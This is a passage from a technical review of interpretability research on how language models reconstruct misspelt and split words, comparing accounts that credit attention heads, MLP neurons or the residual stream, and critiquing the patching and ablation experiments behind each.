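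Over some 6,400 such pairs, patching the second layer's attention closed 53% of the gap between the unpatched run and the successful one, more than patching any other single component. Patching three of the layer's heads together closed 39%. The effect was about an eighth as large for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", so it isn't just the usual result of attention carrying information from one token to the next. On their account, an MLP layer then composes the word from what the heads deliver. They found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested.

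"Err / or" also shows that models sometimes fail to join pieces even when every letter is correct. Given "advance / d", Llama 2 7B predicted "raft" and "iet" next, apparently because it treated the final "d" as the start of a new word. Typos can also produce misleading final fragments, as with "neg".

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether joining matters for a model's answers. They gave instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions split into single letters. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 2.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 35.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The team also blocked attention between letters that belong to the same original token. Accuracy dropped substantially when the block began in the early layers, and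 far less when it began later. Blocking this attention in only the first five layers also reduced the share of original tokens that the team could decode from the model's internal states.

This is direct evidence, which Wang and colleagues do not provide, that models need the connections inside a word. However, the experiment does not single out any heads, and all the letters are correct and in order. As printed, the formula for the block also stops each letter from attending to itself, which could cause some of the loss.

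### An informal test with "comptuer"

For misspelt words, the most direct test of a joining head is the informal blog investigation of Llama 3.2 1B. It was its author's first interpretability project, so it is best treated as exploratory. The author noticed a first-layer head, L0H3, that moves information between tokens of the same word. Prompted for the meaning of "comptuer", the model wrote that it means a computer. When the author set the head's output to zero, the model wrote that it means "to be a part of something" and called it a verb. Zeroing the head had no noticeable effect on text without typos.

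The author then switched off each head in turn on a small dataset. In the final version of the test, the model either wrote the corrected word or repeated the misspelling, and the author measured the difference between the model's scores for these two outputs. Every typo swapped the first two letters of a word, and the author kept only cases that the intact model got right. L0H3 was the only head with a large effect.

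L0H3 may well be one of the heads that Wang and colleagues found, since they single out heads 2 and 3 in the lowest layer of the instruction-tuned version of the same model. If both sources number the heads from zero, an attention measure and an ablation independently led to the same head.

Switching off the first few MLP layers damaged the model's performance on everything, so it revealed nothing specific about typos. Decoding the output of L0H3 into vocabulary entries was expected to produce the previous fragment, but rarely did. Most of the decoded tokens instead began with the last letter of that fragment. The head apparently carries some information about the fragment, but it isn't clear what.

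An earlier version of the test used the average prediction error over the whole text, and several other heads seemed to matter. The author attributed this to the measure, which depends on much more than typo correction. But the final version also removed the surrounding context, so it would have missed any of those heads that used context to help correct typos. The author also notes that backup heads could have masked the importance of others.

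### Where the two views part

Tsuji and colleagues hold that heads repair typos by drawing on context broadly, without focusing on specific tokens, while Wang and colleagues hold that particular heads focus on the word's own tokens. The two teams worked with some of the same models, including Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, but their experiments have little else in common.

| | Tsuji and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
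|---|---|---|
| Damage | One random character inserted into each chosen token | A run of inner letters shuffled |
| Damaged words | The most important tokens of a definition | Words of ten or more letters in a passage |
| Context | Always complete | From complete to none |
| Measure of success | Correct answer | Similarity to the intact word's vector |
| Measure of a head | Evenness of attention over the whole prompt | Attention from the word's last token to the word |
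| Correctly spelt split control | Yes | No |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how each team selects heads. The typo-head score subtracts a head's response to the split input, so a head that joins "y / oung" and "you / neg" the same way scores close to zero, and Tsuji and colleagues would not select it. The same head would stand out in the analysis by Wang and colleagues, who did not subtract that response. The two lists of heads could therefore differ almost completely even if each team is right about the heads it lists.

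The patching results make this more likely. When Busigin and Pinter patched the heads' queries, keys or attention patterns, almost nothing changed. Nearly all of the effect came from the values, the content the heads copied from the first token. A head can evidently contribute a lot to reconstruction without changing where it attends, and the typo-head score would not detect such a head.

The same change in attention can also be interpreted in opposite ways under the two measures. When the head in the earlier example moves 0.3 of its weight from the opening marker to "you", its attention has widened according to the typo-head score. But if "neg" keeps a weight of 0.1, the head's contribution to AttentionSelf rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which Wang and colleagues would interpret as a stronger focus on the word.

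The views may not conflict over context either. A model could reconstruct "young" from its fragments and then use the rest of the definition to reach "cygnet". The views conflict only if context improves the vector at the damaged word itself, for example if the layer 5 head in Gemma 2 9B used "refined" to repair "pbrocessed". Measuring SemRecScore at "pbrocessed" with and without "refined" would test this. The results for long scrambled words suggest the difference would be small. It could be larger for short words with misleading fragments, which neither team examined in this way.

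The joining view has better evidence than the wide-context view on how models reconstruct words, because when researchers intervened on the connections between fragments, the word's representation or the model's answers got worse. But nearly all of those interventions used correctly spelt words. The wide-context view may still be right about how models get from a damaged definition to an answer, which most of the joining studies don't test.

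### One head with three jobs

A single attention head can also do several jobs, which complicates the question of which heads do which work. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example in Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from the researchers' employer, Anthropic. Earlier research had identified an early-layer head that attends from one line break to a previous one and helps the model keep track of line width. In a broader sample of text, the same head also joins split words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

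The team checked the three behaviours with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Luger and colleagues consider this a strong hint, not proof, because activations can differ in ways that don't affect attention. A better test, which nobody has done, would replace the head with three single-purpose heads and check that together they reproduce its output. The description of each behaviour may also be incomplete. For example, the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999, but the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986.

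A head can do unrelated jobs because its output can point in many directions, and later layers can use the direction to distinguish the jobs. A single MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers need the activity of other neurons to interpret its output.

One head can therefore join the pieces of a word and also connect tokens from different words. Tsuji and colleagues would call the first job local and the link between line breaks global. Linking line breaks is very different from using "refined" to interpret "pbrocessed", and no study has yet shown a single head that both follows meaning across a sentence and repairs words, although the architecture allows it. Head 11 in layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, which marks sentence boundaries and possibly detects typos, might have a similar mix of jobs.

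Jobs that look different can also turn out to be the same job. Luger and colleagues studied another head that appears in multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue. Its activations formed a single cloud, and their best guess is that it does one general job, finding the content that the model is about to repeat. Tracking context and repairing words could likewise be one job if a head brings in whatever helps to identify the current word, from inside or outside that word.

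Either possibility makes it risky to infer a head's role from its attention map on one definition, because the map may show only one of the head's functions. Switching the head off removes all its functions at once, so accuracy may fall for a reason unrelated to the typo. A more precise experiment would block only the head's attention from "neg" to "you" and then, in a separate test, only its attention from "neg" to everything outside the word. Yang and colleagues did something close to the first test, but for all heads at once and with correctly spelt words.

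## The view that MLP neurons do the core of the repair

Heads can bring "you" to the position of "neg", but some component still has to turn the two fragments into "young". On another view, neurons in the MLP layers do this. Tsuji and colleagues call the typo neurons in a model's middle layers the core of typo-fixing from global context. Kaplan and colleagues offer a fuller mechanism, in which the MLP layers store words and supply the right one once attention has gathered its pieces. The two accounts are less compatible than they seem, because the typo-neuron score filters out many of the neurons that would supply the word.

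### Scoring neurons by their response to typos

The typo-neuron score works much like the typo-head score, but it measures activation, and only at a few positions. For a prompt $x$, these positions $M_x$ are the tokens of the damaged word and the last position before the answer, which holds an opening quotation mark. If $f(x_{1..m}, n)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at position $m$, the neuron's average on a dataset $X$ is

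$$s_n^{X} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\frac{1}{|M_x|}\sum_{m \in M_x} f(x_{1..m}, n)$$

As they do for heads, Tsuji and colleagues then subtract the larger of the clean and split averages from the typo average to get the neuron's score, $\Delta_n$. They define "typo neurons" as the 0.5% of neurons with the highest $\Delta_n$, which would be 1,000 neurons in a model with 200,000.

An example with invented activations shows what the split control does. It uses only the definition "a young swan" and two neurons.

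| Version | Tokens scored | Neuron A | Mean of A | Neuron B | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | young / ' | 0, 0.3 | 0.15 | 0, 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Typo | you / neg / ' | 0, 2.4, 0.3 | 0.90 | 0, 2.4, 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Split | y / oung / ' | 0, 2.4, 0.3 | 0.90 | 0, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.20 |

Both neurons become active at "neg", so a comparison with the clean version alone would give each +0.75. But neuron A is just as active at "oung", so its $\Delta_n$ is 0. It reacts to the last piece of a split word, whether or not the spelling is right. Neuron B hardly reacts to "oung", so its $\Delta_n$ is +0.70, and only B could qualify as a typo neuron.

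In the real models, most neurons score close to zero and a few score far higher. Tsuji and colleagues compare this with earlier findings of "knowledge neurons" and "skill neurons", small groups that matter for particular facts or tasks. With 16 typos, the highest scores rise in every model while the average stays near zero. The ranking of neurons is also fairly stable between one typo and 16, scoring 0.88 to 0.96 on the measure that gave 0.98 to 1.00 for heads.

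Any ranking has a top 0.5%, so the evidence is how far these few neurons stand out from the rest. That gap depends partly on scale, because the score uses raw activations. A neuron that normally varies between 0 and 50 can get a high $\Delta_n$ from a change that is small for that neuron. A high score also doesn't guarantee a large influence. The models in the study use gated MLP layers, which multiply the output of the activation function by a second number before a neuron writes to the stream. Tsuji and colleagues define a neuron as the output of the activation function, so if they measured it before this multiplication, a neuron with a higher score could still write less.

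### Which neurons the score misses

As with heads, a high score may mean that a neuron repairs typos or that typos disturb it. Tsuji and colleagues compared 100 definitions that a Gemma 2 model still answered correctly after a typo with 100 that it then got wrong. In each of the three models, some groups of layers had more typo neurons in the wrong cases, so at least some of these neurons are probably disturbed by typos rather than repairing them. Other typo neurons were more common in the correct cases. Switching typo neurons off also lowers accuracy on clean definitions, which suggests that they do more general work too.

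The score can also miss neurons that respond to typos. Suppose a neuron is active only at the quotation mark before the answer, and a typo raises its activation there from 1.0 to 1.3. The clean version has two scored positions, so the neuron's mean is 0.50. The typo version has three, so its mean is 0.43, and $\Delta_n$ is negative. How often this happens in practice is unknown. It matters mostly for bypass, because a neuron that helps the model reach "cygnet" without reconstructing "young" might well act at that last position.

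Neurons that help identify one particular word are even less likely to score highly. Imagine a neuron that reaches an activation of 5 at "neg" and is inactive for every other damaged word. If 10 of the 5,000 definitions contain a damaged "young", its average on the typo dataset is about 0.003. A neuron that adds just 0.1 at one of three positions in every definition averages 0.033, ten times as much. These numbers are invented too, but averaging over the dataset does make the score favour neurons that react to many different typos. Such a neuron can't identify the intended word on its own, because it always writes along the same direction. It could signal that something is misspelt, help suppress a misleading fragment, or supply part of the answer in combination with other neurons.

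A neuron that writes "young" is therefore unlikely to be a typo neuron, and the split control removes it if it also responds to "y / oung". Typo neurons may well help with repair, but they are poor evidence that MLP layers supply the intended word.

### Looking the word up

The idea that models merge tokens into words internally, a process called detokenisation, is older than the work on typos. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) credits the description of this process to Elhage and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on the softmax linear unit activation function, and to Gurnee and colleagues (2023). Elhage and colleagues reported that early layers convert token representations into coherent units such as words. Kaplan and colleagues note that the early observations came from specific case studies, and set out to test the process more broadly.

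Their account starts from the idea that an MLP layer works as a memory. The formula for a classic MLP layer can be rewritten as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = b_2 + \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h + b_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron has a key $k_i$, which it compares with the stream $h$, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the stream in proportion to the match. If the keys respond to combinations of word pieces and the values point towards whole words, the layer can store a vocabulary much larger than the tokenizer's.

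When "unhappiness" is split into "un / h / appiness", attention heads in the first few layers would copy information about "un" and "h" to the position of "appiness", so the residual stream there would hold a mixture of all three. MLP neurons whose keys match this mixture would then add a vector close to the representation of "unhappiness". Several layers may do this, until their additions outweigh the original fragment and later layers can process the position as the whole word.

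Kaplan and colleagues tested the first part by measuring attention in Llama 2 7B for 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia articles. In the second and third layers, the second token attended to the first significantly more than a single-token word attended to the token before it. Attention to the first token then fell by up to 90%, and through most of the middle layers it was lower than for single-token words. This would be expected if the model collects the tokens early and makes little use of them afterward, though attention weights alone can't show what the heads copied.

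*Token Erasure* found a related effect in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of multi-token words and named entities, information about the individual tokens disappears in the early layers. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the word supplied by the MLP layers overwrites this information. This would be especially useful for a typo, since the model needs to remove "neg" as well as add "young". However, the erasure results concern correctly spelt text.

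### How often the word appears

Using the logit lens in Llama 2 7B, Kaplan and colleagues found that at the best single layer, the intended word was the closest vocabulary entry for more than 80% of split words and about 40% of misspelt ones. It was the closest entry in at least one layer for 93.2% of split words and 66% of misspelt ones. Different typos broke the same word into quite different pieces. "Development" became "de / vel / p / oment" when two letters changed places, "de / vel / oment" when one disappeared, and "dev / elf / op / ment" with an extra "f". Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B showed a similar pattern across layers, and Llama 3 and Mistral recovered misspelt words better than Llama 2.

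Tsuji and colleagues describe these inputs as isolated words, but in the latest version of the study, 100 tokens of text precede each word, so global context could have helped. It seems to have added little, since success rates were only slightly lower without that text. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found for scrambled words.

The lens doesn't work for words like "unhappiness" that have no token of their own. For these, the team took the vector at the last piece, inserted it into a prompt to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote out all the original pieces. Llama 2 7B succeeded for 64% of the words with vectors from the sixth to eighth layers, and for 77.4% with a vector from at least one layer. The vector therefore contains the word in a form the model can use. The model may not store the remaining 22.6% of words, or may store them in a form this test misses.

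The team also tested whether the model distinguishes real words from invented ones. They shuffled the pieces of 10,000 real words to make nonwords and trained a simple classifier on the vectors at the last piece. It reached 89% accuracy in the middle layers. It mistook some nonwords, such as "nonwith" and "quadruropic", for real words, which the team attributes to their resemblance to real words. A store of words that responds to near misses would help with typos, but the classifier's errors are only a hint that the model has one.

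To see where the intended words come from, Kaplan and colleagues applied the lens to the raw output of each MLP layer for the same misspelt words. The intended word appeared there a few layers before it appeared in the stream. It was the closest entry to at least one MLP output for 70% of the words, compared with 66% for the stream. (The paper's introduction gives the MLP figure as 85% and doesn't explain the difference.) This is the most direct evidence that MLP layers supply the intended word when the spelling is wrong. But the lens was applied to whole layers, so the word may come from one neuron or from the combined output of thousands.

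Kaplan and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with the finding by Wang and colleagues that raw MLP outputs often move slightly away from the intact word. But Wang and colleagues compared the outputs with the intact word's running vector at the same depth, which contains everything earlier layers have added, while Kaplan and colleagues compared them with the word's embedding. An MLP output could closely resemble the embedding but hardly resemble the running vector. The two teams also studied different models, so both results may be right.

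### Removing what the MLP layers add

If the MLP layers supply the word, removing their output should stop it from appearing. Kaplan and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B with correctly spelt words ending in "-ing", "-ion" or "-est", each split before the suffix, as in "eat / ing". For each word, they used the lens to find the MLP layers whose output at the suffix matched the whole word, about 5% of the layers (one or two out of 32), and set those outputs to zero. The share of words that the lens could recover from the stream fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs made almost no difference.

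The method partly causes the drop, because the team removed the outputs that pointed most clearly towards the word and then measured how clearly the stream pointed towards it. This measure would fall even if the model had other ways to use the word. Still, the result shows that no other component made up for the loss, at least in a form the lens can detect.

A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. The team asked for the capitals of countries whose names normally form a single token. The model answered 95% correctly with the names intact and 88% with the names split in two. Zeroing random MLP outputs reduced this to 74%, and zeroing the ones that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%. So these outputs affect the model's answers as well as the lens readings. It would help to know how the same procedure affects intact names. MLP layers may also write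 "France" at an unsplit "France". If removing those outputs hurt accuracy just as much, they would be important for recalling facts about France, not specifically for reassembling its name.

### Retrieval or composition

Busigin and Pinter agree that MLP layers produce the word but dispute that the layers look it up. Their patching experiments on heads used pairs of splits with the same last token. To study the MLP layers, they used 6,254 pairs with the same first token, such as "fo / lder", which Llama 2 7B reconstructs well, and "fo / od", which it reconstructs badly. Because both splits begin with "fo", attention brings almost the same information to the last piece. Swapping in the second layer's attention output from the successful run closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping in that layer's MLP output closed 53%.

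The MLP patch also changed the model's predictions. Before the patch, the most likely next token after the failed split matched the most likely next token after the intact source word ("folder" in this example) in 1.9% of cases. After the patch, the two matched in 26.8% of cases, compared with 64% for the successful split. Patching in an MLP output from an unrelated word raised the match rate only to 2.9%.

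However, the patched output might carry more information about "lder" than about "folder". The MLP layer's input includes the last token as well as what attention has brought to it, so the patch puts a response to "lder" into a run that contained "od". Patching from an unrelated word doesn't rule this out, because both of its pieces differ from those of "folder". Patching from "ho / lder" would be a better control, because only the first piece differs. If that moved "fo / od" towards "folder" just as far, the MLP output would mostly be passing on the last piece.

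The heads' output gives a clearer reason to think that the MLP layers contribute to the repair. The output of the three most important heads has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the alignment is probably not an accident, but it is very weak. The heads supply information that depends on the first piece, and later components have to build the word from it.

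Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP layer builds the word by a continuous transformation. They multiplied the layer's output at the last piece of the word by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. The similarity between the final vector and that of the intact word was 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$, rose smoothly to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, and then declined. Because they saw no threshold or sudden step, they ruled out retrieval of discrete entries.

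This argument seems hasty, because they scaled the output after the layer had computed it. If the layer had looked up a stored vector for "folder", half of that vector would still push the stream half as far towards "folder". A test of retrieval would vary the layer's input, for example by gradually strengthening the signal from the first piece, and check whether the output changes smoothly or jumps. Averaging over many words can also hide jumps that occur at different points for different words. The evidence for retrieval has a similar weakness, since the lens used by Kaplan and colleagues shows only whether a word is the closest entry, so any gradual change looks like a sudden success.

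If a layer retrieves whole words, a misspelling close enough to "young" would trigger the full entry, and the model would lose very little. If it composes words from fragments, a wrong fragment would give a vector that is partly "young" and partly something else. Wang and colleagues found that similarity to the intact word falls steadily as scrambling increases. This looks like composition, but an average over thousands of words would also fall steadily if each word were either retrieved or lost and heavier scrambling caused more of them to be lost.

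### Heads and MLP layers in a one-layer model

In a large model, many layers of heads and neurons overlap, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied a much simpler case. Some of their models had a single layer of attention followed by an MLP block, and these models learned to continue 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits. Random bits have no grammar or meaning, so the models could succeed only by memorising the sequences.

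Halfway through training, the team replaced all the sequences with new ones. The models learned the new set faster than the first, but forgot the first set almost completely. The team then combined the attention weights from the end of training with the MLP weights from just before the switch. This hybrid recalled the first set at better than chance, even though its heads had since adapted to the new sequences. The MLP block evidently held most of the memories, while the heads did something that worked for both sets.

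To find out what the heads contributed, Nguyen and colleagues gave the models 1,000 unseen sequences and trained simple classifiers to identify each sequence from the models' internal states. The classifiers were right more than 80% of the time when they used the heads' output, but well below 50% of the time when they used the MLP output, presumably because that output is used to predict the next bit and no longer has to identify the sequence. Models whose attention weights stayed at zero throughout training failed to learn the sequences. The heads therefore seem to provide a reusable summary of the context, which the MLP block uses to retrieve what it has stored.

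The study includes no damaged input, so it doesn't test repair. But the team's simplified mathematical model of the process suggests how such a memory could tolerate errors. It gives each stored sequence $\mu$ a probability of

$$\pi_\mu = \frac{e^{\eta\, \hat{\varphi} \cdot \varphi_\mu}}{\sum_{\mu'} e^{\eta\, \hat{\varphi} \cdot \varphi_{\mu'}}}$$

where $\hat{\varphi}$ is the heads' summary of the sequence so far, $\varphi_\mu$ is the stored key for sequence $\mu$, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the best match wins. Leave aside the compression by the heads and write each bit as +1 or −1. A 50-bit beginning then scores 50 against its own sequence, and typically about 7 above or below zero against an unrelated one. One wrong bit lowers the correct score only to 48, so the right sequence still wins easily.

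Misspelled words are harder to repair than corrupted random bits because many words are spelled almost alike. A store of English words contains both "form" and "from", so a misspelling can match the wrong entry. The heads in the one-layer models also learned to read from fixed positions. If an inserted letter added a token, everything after it would move by one place and these heads would read the wrong bits. Large language models have heads that follow relative position, so they may handle insertions better.

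### Instead of the heads, or after them?

None of this evidence shows neurons repairing a split word without heads. In each account, attention brings the pieces together and the MLP layers then work on the result. The architecture partly determines this order, and a one-layer model allows no other. The experiments also showed that the connections inside a word matter, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. The last piece and the general context could have been enough, for example. When Yang and colleagues blocked attention between the letters of a word in the early layers, accuracy fell substantially.

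Neurons do some useful work before the heads deliver any information about earlier pieces, though. In Llama 2 7B, the last piece receives no information about the first until the second layer. When Busigin and Pinter zeroed the first MLP layer's output at the last piece, this did about as much damage as zeroing the second layer's. The first layer can only have been processing the last piece by itself, perhaps preparing it for the later merger. Alternatively, zeroing such an early layer may disrupt everything after it, as happened in the informal test on Llama 3.2 1B.

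Neurons may also handle some typos with very little help from the attention heads. If the damage leaves a distinctive last piece, as in "un / g / appiness", the MLP layers might recognise most of the word from "appiness" alone. For "you / neg", where neither piece resembles the intended word, they depend much more on information from the heads.

Whether neurons do the "core" of the repair is harder to settle, because the answer depends on which splits are compared. Busigin and Pinter found that the second layer's MLP output mattered most when the splits differed in the last piece. When they differed in the first piece, that layer's attention output mattered most, and no single MLP layer closed more than 28% of the gap. If the same holds for misspelt words, the MLP layers would look like the core of the repair when a typo changes only the last piece, and the heads would when it changes only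 the first, even if the model handled both typos in the same way.

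## The view that repair belongs to no particular component

If the apparent core of the repair depends on which end of the word a typo changes, there may be no core. Garg and Beck come closest to arguing this, since they attribute repair to the accumulated residual stream rather than to any specialised head.

### Number sequences in models without MLP layers

Their main evidence comes from two small transformers they trained from scratch, one with four layers and one with ten. Each layer has eight attention heads and no MLP. The models learned to continue sequences of whole numbers that follow one of four rules. Some sequences rise by a constant step, some fall by a constant step, some alternate between adding and subtracting, and in the rest the step grows by one each time.

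Garg and Beck call the recovery spontaneous because the training sequences were intact and contained no wrong numbers. The term is slightly generous, since they trained the models with dropout, which randomly zeroes some of a network's internal values and so rewards the network for coping with missing information.

To test the models, they replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers in a sequence with zeros or with other numbers from inside or outside the sequence's range. They never changed the last number. One damaged sequence of 40 numbers ends in "676, 712, 749, 0, 826", where the zero replaces 787. The correct continuation is 866.

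A model could find this by reconstruction, working out that the zero should be 787, which makes the last step 39, and then adding 40 to 826. But it doesn't need the missing number. The step from 712 to 749 is 37, so the next three steps must be 38, 39 and 40, and the answer is again 866. Bypass is even easier when the step is constant, because any intact pair of neighbours gives the step.

When zeros replaced the damaged numbers, the ten-layer model's accuracy fell from 0.949 at 10% damage to 0.670 at 30% and 0.226 at 50%. Even at 50%, a sequence of 40 numbers has about nine intact pairs of neighbours on average, so the model often fails when the remaining numbers would be enough. Garg and Beck then trained it further on sequences with half the numbers damaged. Before this training, accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were wrong. Afterwards, it didn't fall that far until 90%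 were wrong, and accuracy on intact sequences hardly changed. The large gain suggests that the original recovery was a by-product of learning the sequences and not a well-developed mechanism.

Number sequences also differ from misspelt words in that every number is a single token both before and after the damage, so there are no fragments to join. The experiment therefore can't be evidence against the view that heads repair words by joining fragments.

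### Where the damage makes a difference

To locate the repair, Garg and Beck used activation patching to copy vectors from the intact sequence into a run on the damaged one. They patched damaged and undamaged positions separately at each layer, and measured how much the logit of the correct number changed per position. (A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability.)

At layer 0, the first of the ten layers, patching a damaged position changed the logit about 20 times as much as patching an undamaged one. By layers 3 and 4, this had reversed, and patching a damaged position had almost no effect. In the late layers, nearly all the effect came from patching the prediction position, where the model produces the next number. That position had 17 times the effect of the other undamaged positions, but the reversal also appears when it is excluded.

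Much of the pattern that Garg and Beck describe as a two-phase process of repair follows from the setup. Before the first layer, the vectors at undamaged positions are identical in both runs, so patching them would change nothing. After the last layer, only the prediction position can affect the output. A model that never recovered from damage would also show a shift from the damaged positions to the prediction position. The measure also uses the absolute size of the change, so it combines patches that help the correct answer with patches that hurt it. It shows where the damage makes a difference at each depth, but not whether the model has repaired anything there.

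The setup doesn't determine what happens in between, so it is more informative that the reversal comes early and involves undamaged positions besides the last one. This fits the idea that many positions share the work. Each layer's attention output also contributed about the same amount at the undamaged positions, while the effect carried forward in the residual stream grew from layer 0 to layer 4. This gradual build-up is the main reason for the emphasis on the residual stream.

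The lack of any late effect at the damaged positions is harder to interpret. The model may have reconstructed the missing numbers, so the intact vectors add nothing new. Later layers may instead take no information from those positions. Or the damage may already have spread elsewhere, so a patch at its source comes too late. Comparing the vector at a damaged number with its intact counterpart, as Wang and colleagues did for scrambled words, would help distinguish these cases.

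Garg and Beck made that comparison only at the prediction position. The cosine similarity there stayed at about 0.95 across the layers when the model recovered, and dropped to about 0.40 by the last layer when it failed. The last-layer difference is unsurprising, because the model computes its answer from the last-layer vector at that position.

### The same pattern in pretrained models

Garg and Beck looked for the same pattern in Gemma 3 1B, OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B. The models answered science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a passage. The team deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", shuffled the inner letters of words, or inserted irrelevant sentences. One misspelt question begins "George wnats to wram his hndas quickly by rubbing tehm" and asks which skin surface will produce the most heat. The answer choices, including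 the correct "dry palms", stayed intact.

Deletion and replacement reduced accuracy the most, misspelling did less harm, and irrelevant sentences did the least. The patching results resembled those of the number models. Damaged positions had the larger effect in early layers and undamaged positions in later layers, although the layer where this reversed varied by task.

This replication is narrower than it seems, because patching by position needs inputs whose tokens line up. The team therefore patched only replaced and misspelt words, and excluded every example whose token count changed. That would have removed most misspellings that split into extra tokens, such as "youneg", so the misspelt examples that remained are probably unusual.

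A correct answer is also weak evidence of repair in these tasks. After the team replaced half of the question about George, its ending read "and an and will produce an but of?" A model that still chooses "dry palms" may have relied on surviving words such as "warm" and "rubbing", or guessed from the four choices.

### Making a layer's attention uniform

The claim that no specialised head does the repair rests on an ablation test in the ten-layer number model. Garg and Beck took one layer at a time and made the attention of four, six or all eight of its heads uniform, so that each gave equal weight to its own position and every earlier one. These heads still moved information but no longer selected which positions it came from. The table gives the accuracy on sequences damaged with zeros, averaged over the ten layers.

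| Heads with uniform attention | 10% damage | 30% damage | 50% damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | 0.670 | 0.226 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.950 | 0.683 | 0.189 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.939 | 0.653 | 0.200 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.953 | 0.650 | 0.225 |

The differences are small and follow no clear order. At 50% damage, for instance, changing four heads reduced accuracy more than changing all eight, which looks like noise.

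At 10% damage, the averages rule out a single indispensable layer. With all eight heads in a layer made uniform, accuracy averaged 0.953 across the ten layers, so even if it had been perfect for nine of them, it would still have been 0.53 for the tenth. At heavier damage, the same average is compatible with much larger differences between layers. The drop from 0.670 to 0.650 at 30% could mean that every layer matters a little, or that nine layers don't matter and accuracy falls to 0.470 without the tenth's selective attention. The published standard deviations can't distinguish these cases, because they match the spread of individual right and wrong answers, not the spread between layers.

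The test also leaves the selective attention of the other nine layers in place. If two layers each contained a head that could do the same repair, changing either layer alone might have no effect, even if the repair depended entirely on those two heads. Without results for intact sequences, it's also unclear how much of the redundancy is specific to repair, since the model may just have several ways to continue any sequence.

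In a model without MLP layers, only the heads add anything to the residual stream, so repair that draws on the accumulated stream draws on the work of many heads. Contrasting the stream with the heads is therefore misleading here too. The results support a narrower conclusion, that the repair doesn't depend on the selective attention of any one layer, at least when the damage is light. Garg and Beck didn't run the head test on the pretrained models, so there is no such evidence for models with both heads and MLP layers.

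### What attention can do without neurons

The number models show that some repair needs no MLP layer. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, trained a single attention layer to recover a clean vector from a noisy version and a set of context vectors. For some restricted versions of this problem, the layer found the best possible solution. The context vectors act as memories, and the layer moves the noisy vector one step in response to them, which works better than replacing it with any single memory. Attention alone can therefore reconstruct a noisy vector, at least when trained specifically to do so.

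There is also a theoretical reason why attention can replace neurons. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) shows that an MLP neuron with a suitable activation function is equivalent to an attention head that attends only to its own position and to a fixed extra token. A head's attention weights depend nonlinearly on its input, so a head can supply the nonlinear step that a neuron normally provides.

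A model without MLP layers may therefore have learned to use some heads for work that neurons do in other models. Its success doesn't show that MLP layers play no part in repair when a model has them. Garg and Beck found that cosine similarity alone predicted well whether the number models would recover, but a classifier that used the whole vector did much better for the pretrained models. They suggest that MLP layers and knowledge from training shape the relevant information in the pretrained models, but they haven't separated the two influences.

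### Recovery as tolerance

Recovery may not even require a component that responds to the damage. Garg and Beck measured the displacement $e$ that the damage causes in the vector at the prediction position. They then added a fraction $\alpha$ of it to the intact vector $h$ and observed the logit $g$ of the target token. If the later layers respond in proportion to the displacement, then

$$g(h + \alpha e) - g(h) \approx \alpha\, \nabla g(h) \cdot e$$

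At $\alpha = 0.25$, this approximation was close for both recovered and failed examples. With the full displacement, it was still fairly good for recovered examples, but its error was several times larger for failed ones.

This suggests that a correct answer can survive a typo simply because its lead was large enough. Suppose it leads the next best answer by 5 logits, and a typo reduces that lead to 3. The correct answer still ranks first, although no head or neuron has restored anything. Under the definitions used here, this is the simplest form of bypass.

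Garg and Beck also argue that failed examples lie where the response is more curved, and haven't merely moved further from the intact vector. They point out that the error for failed examples was about twice that for recovered ones at $\alpha = 0.25$ and about four times at $\alpha = 1$. But an error due to curvature should grow as $\alpha^2$ in both groups, which would leave the ratio unchanged. The increase in the ratio must come from higher-order terms, which a larger displacement could also produce. So the failed examples may simply be the ones in which the damage moved the vector further.

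### Self-repair after ablation

Another difficulty for the head test is that other components can compensate for an ablated one. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* reports an early demonstration of repair in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind. For 1,209 prompts about facts, the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with the output it produced on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's original answer. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

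Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They start from a head's direct effect (DE), the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They then replace that output and compare the change in the direct effect with the change in the logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

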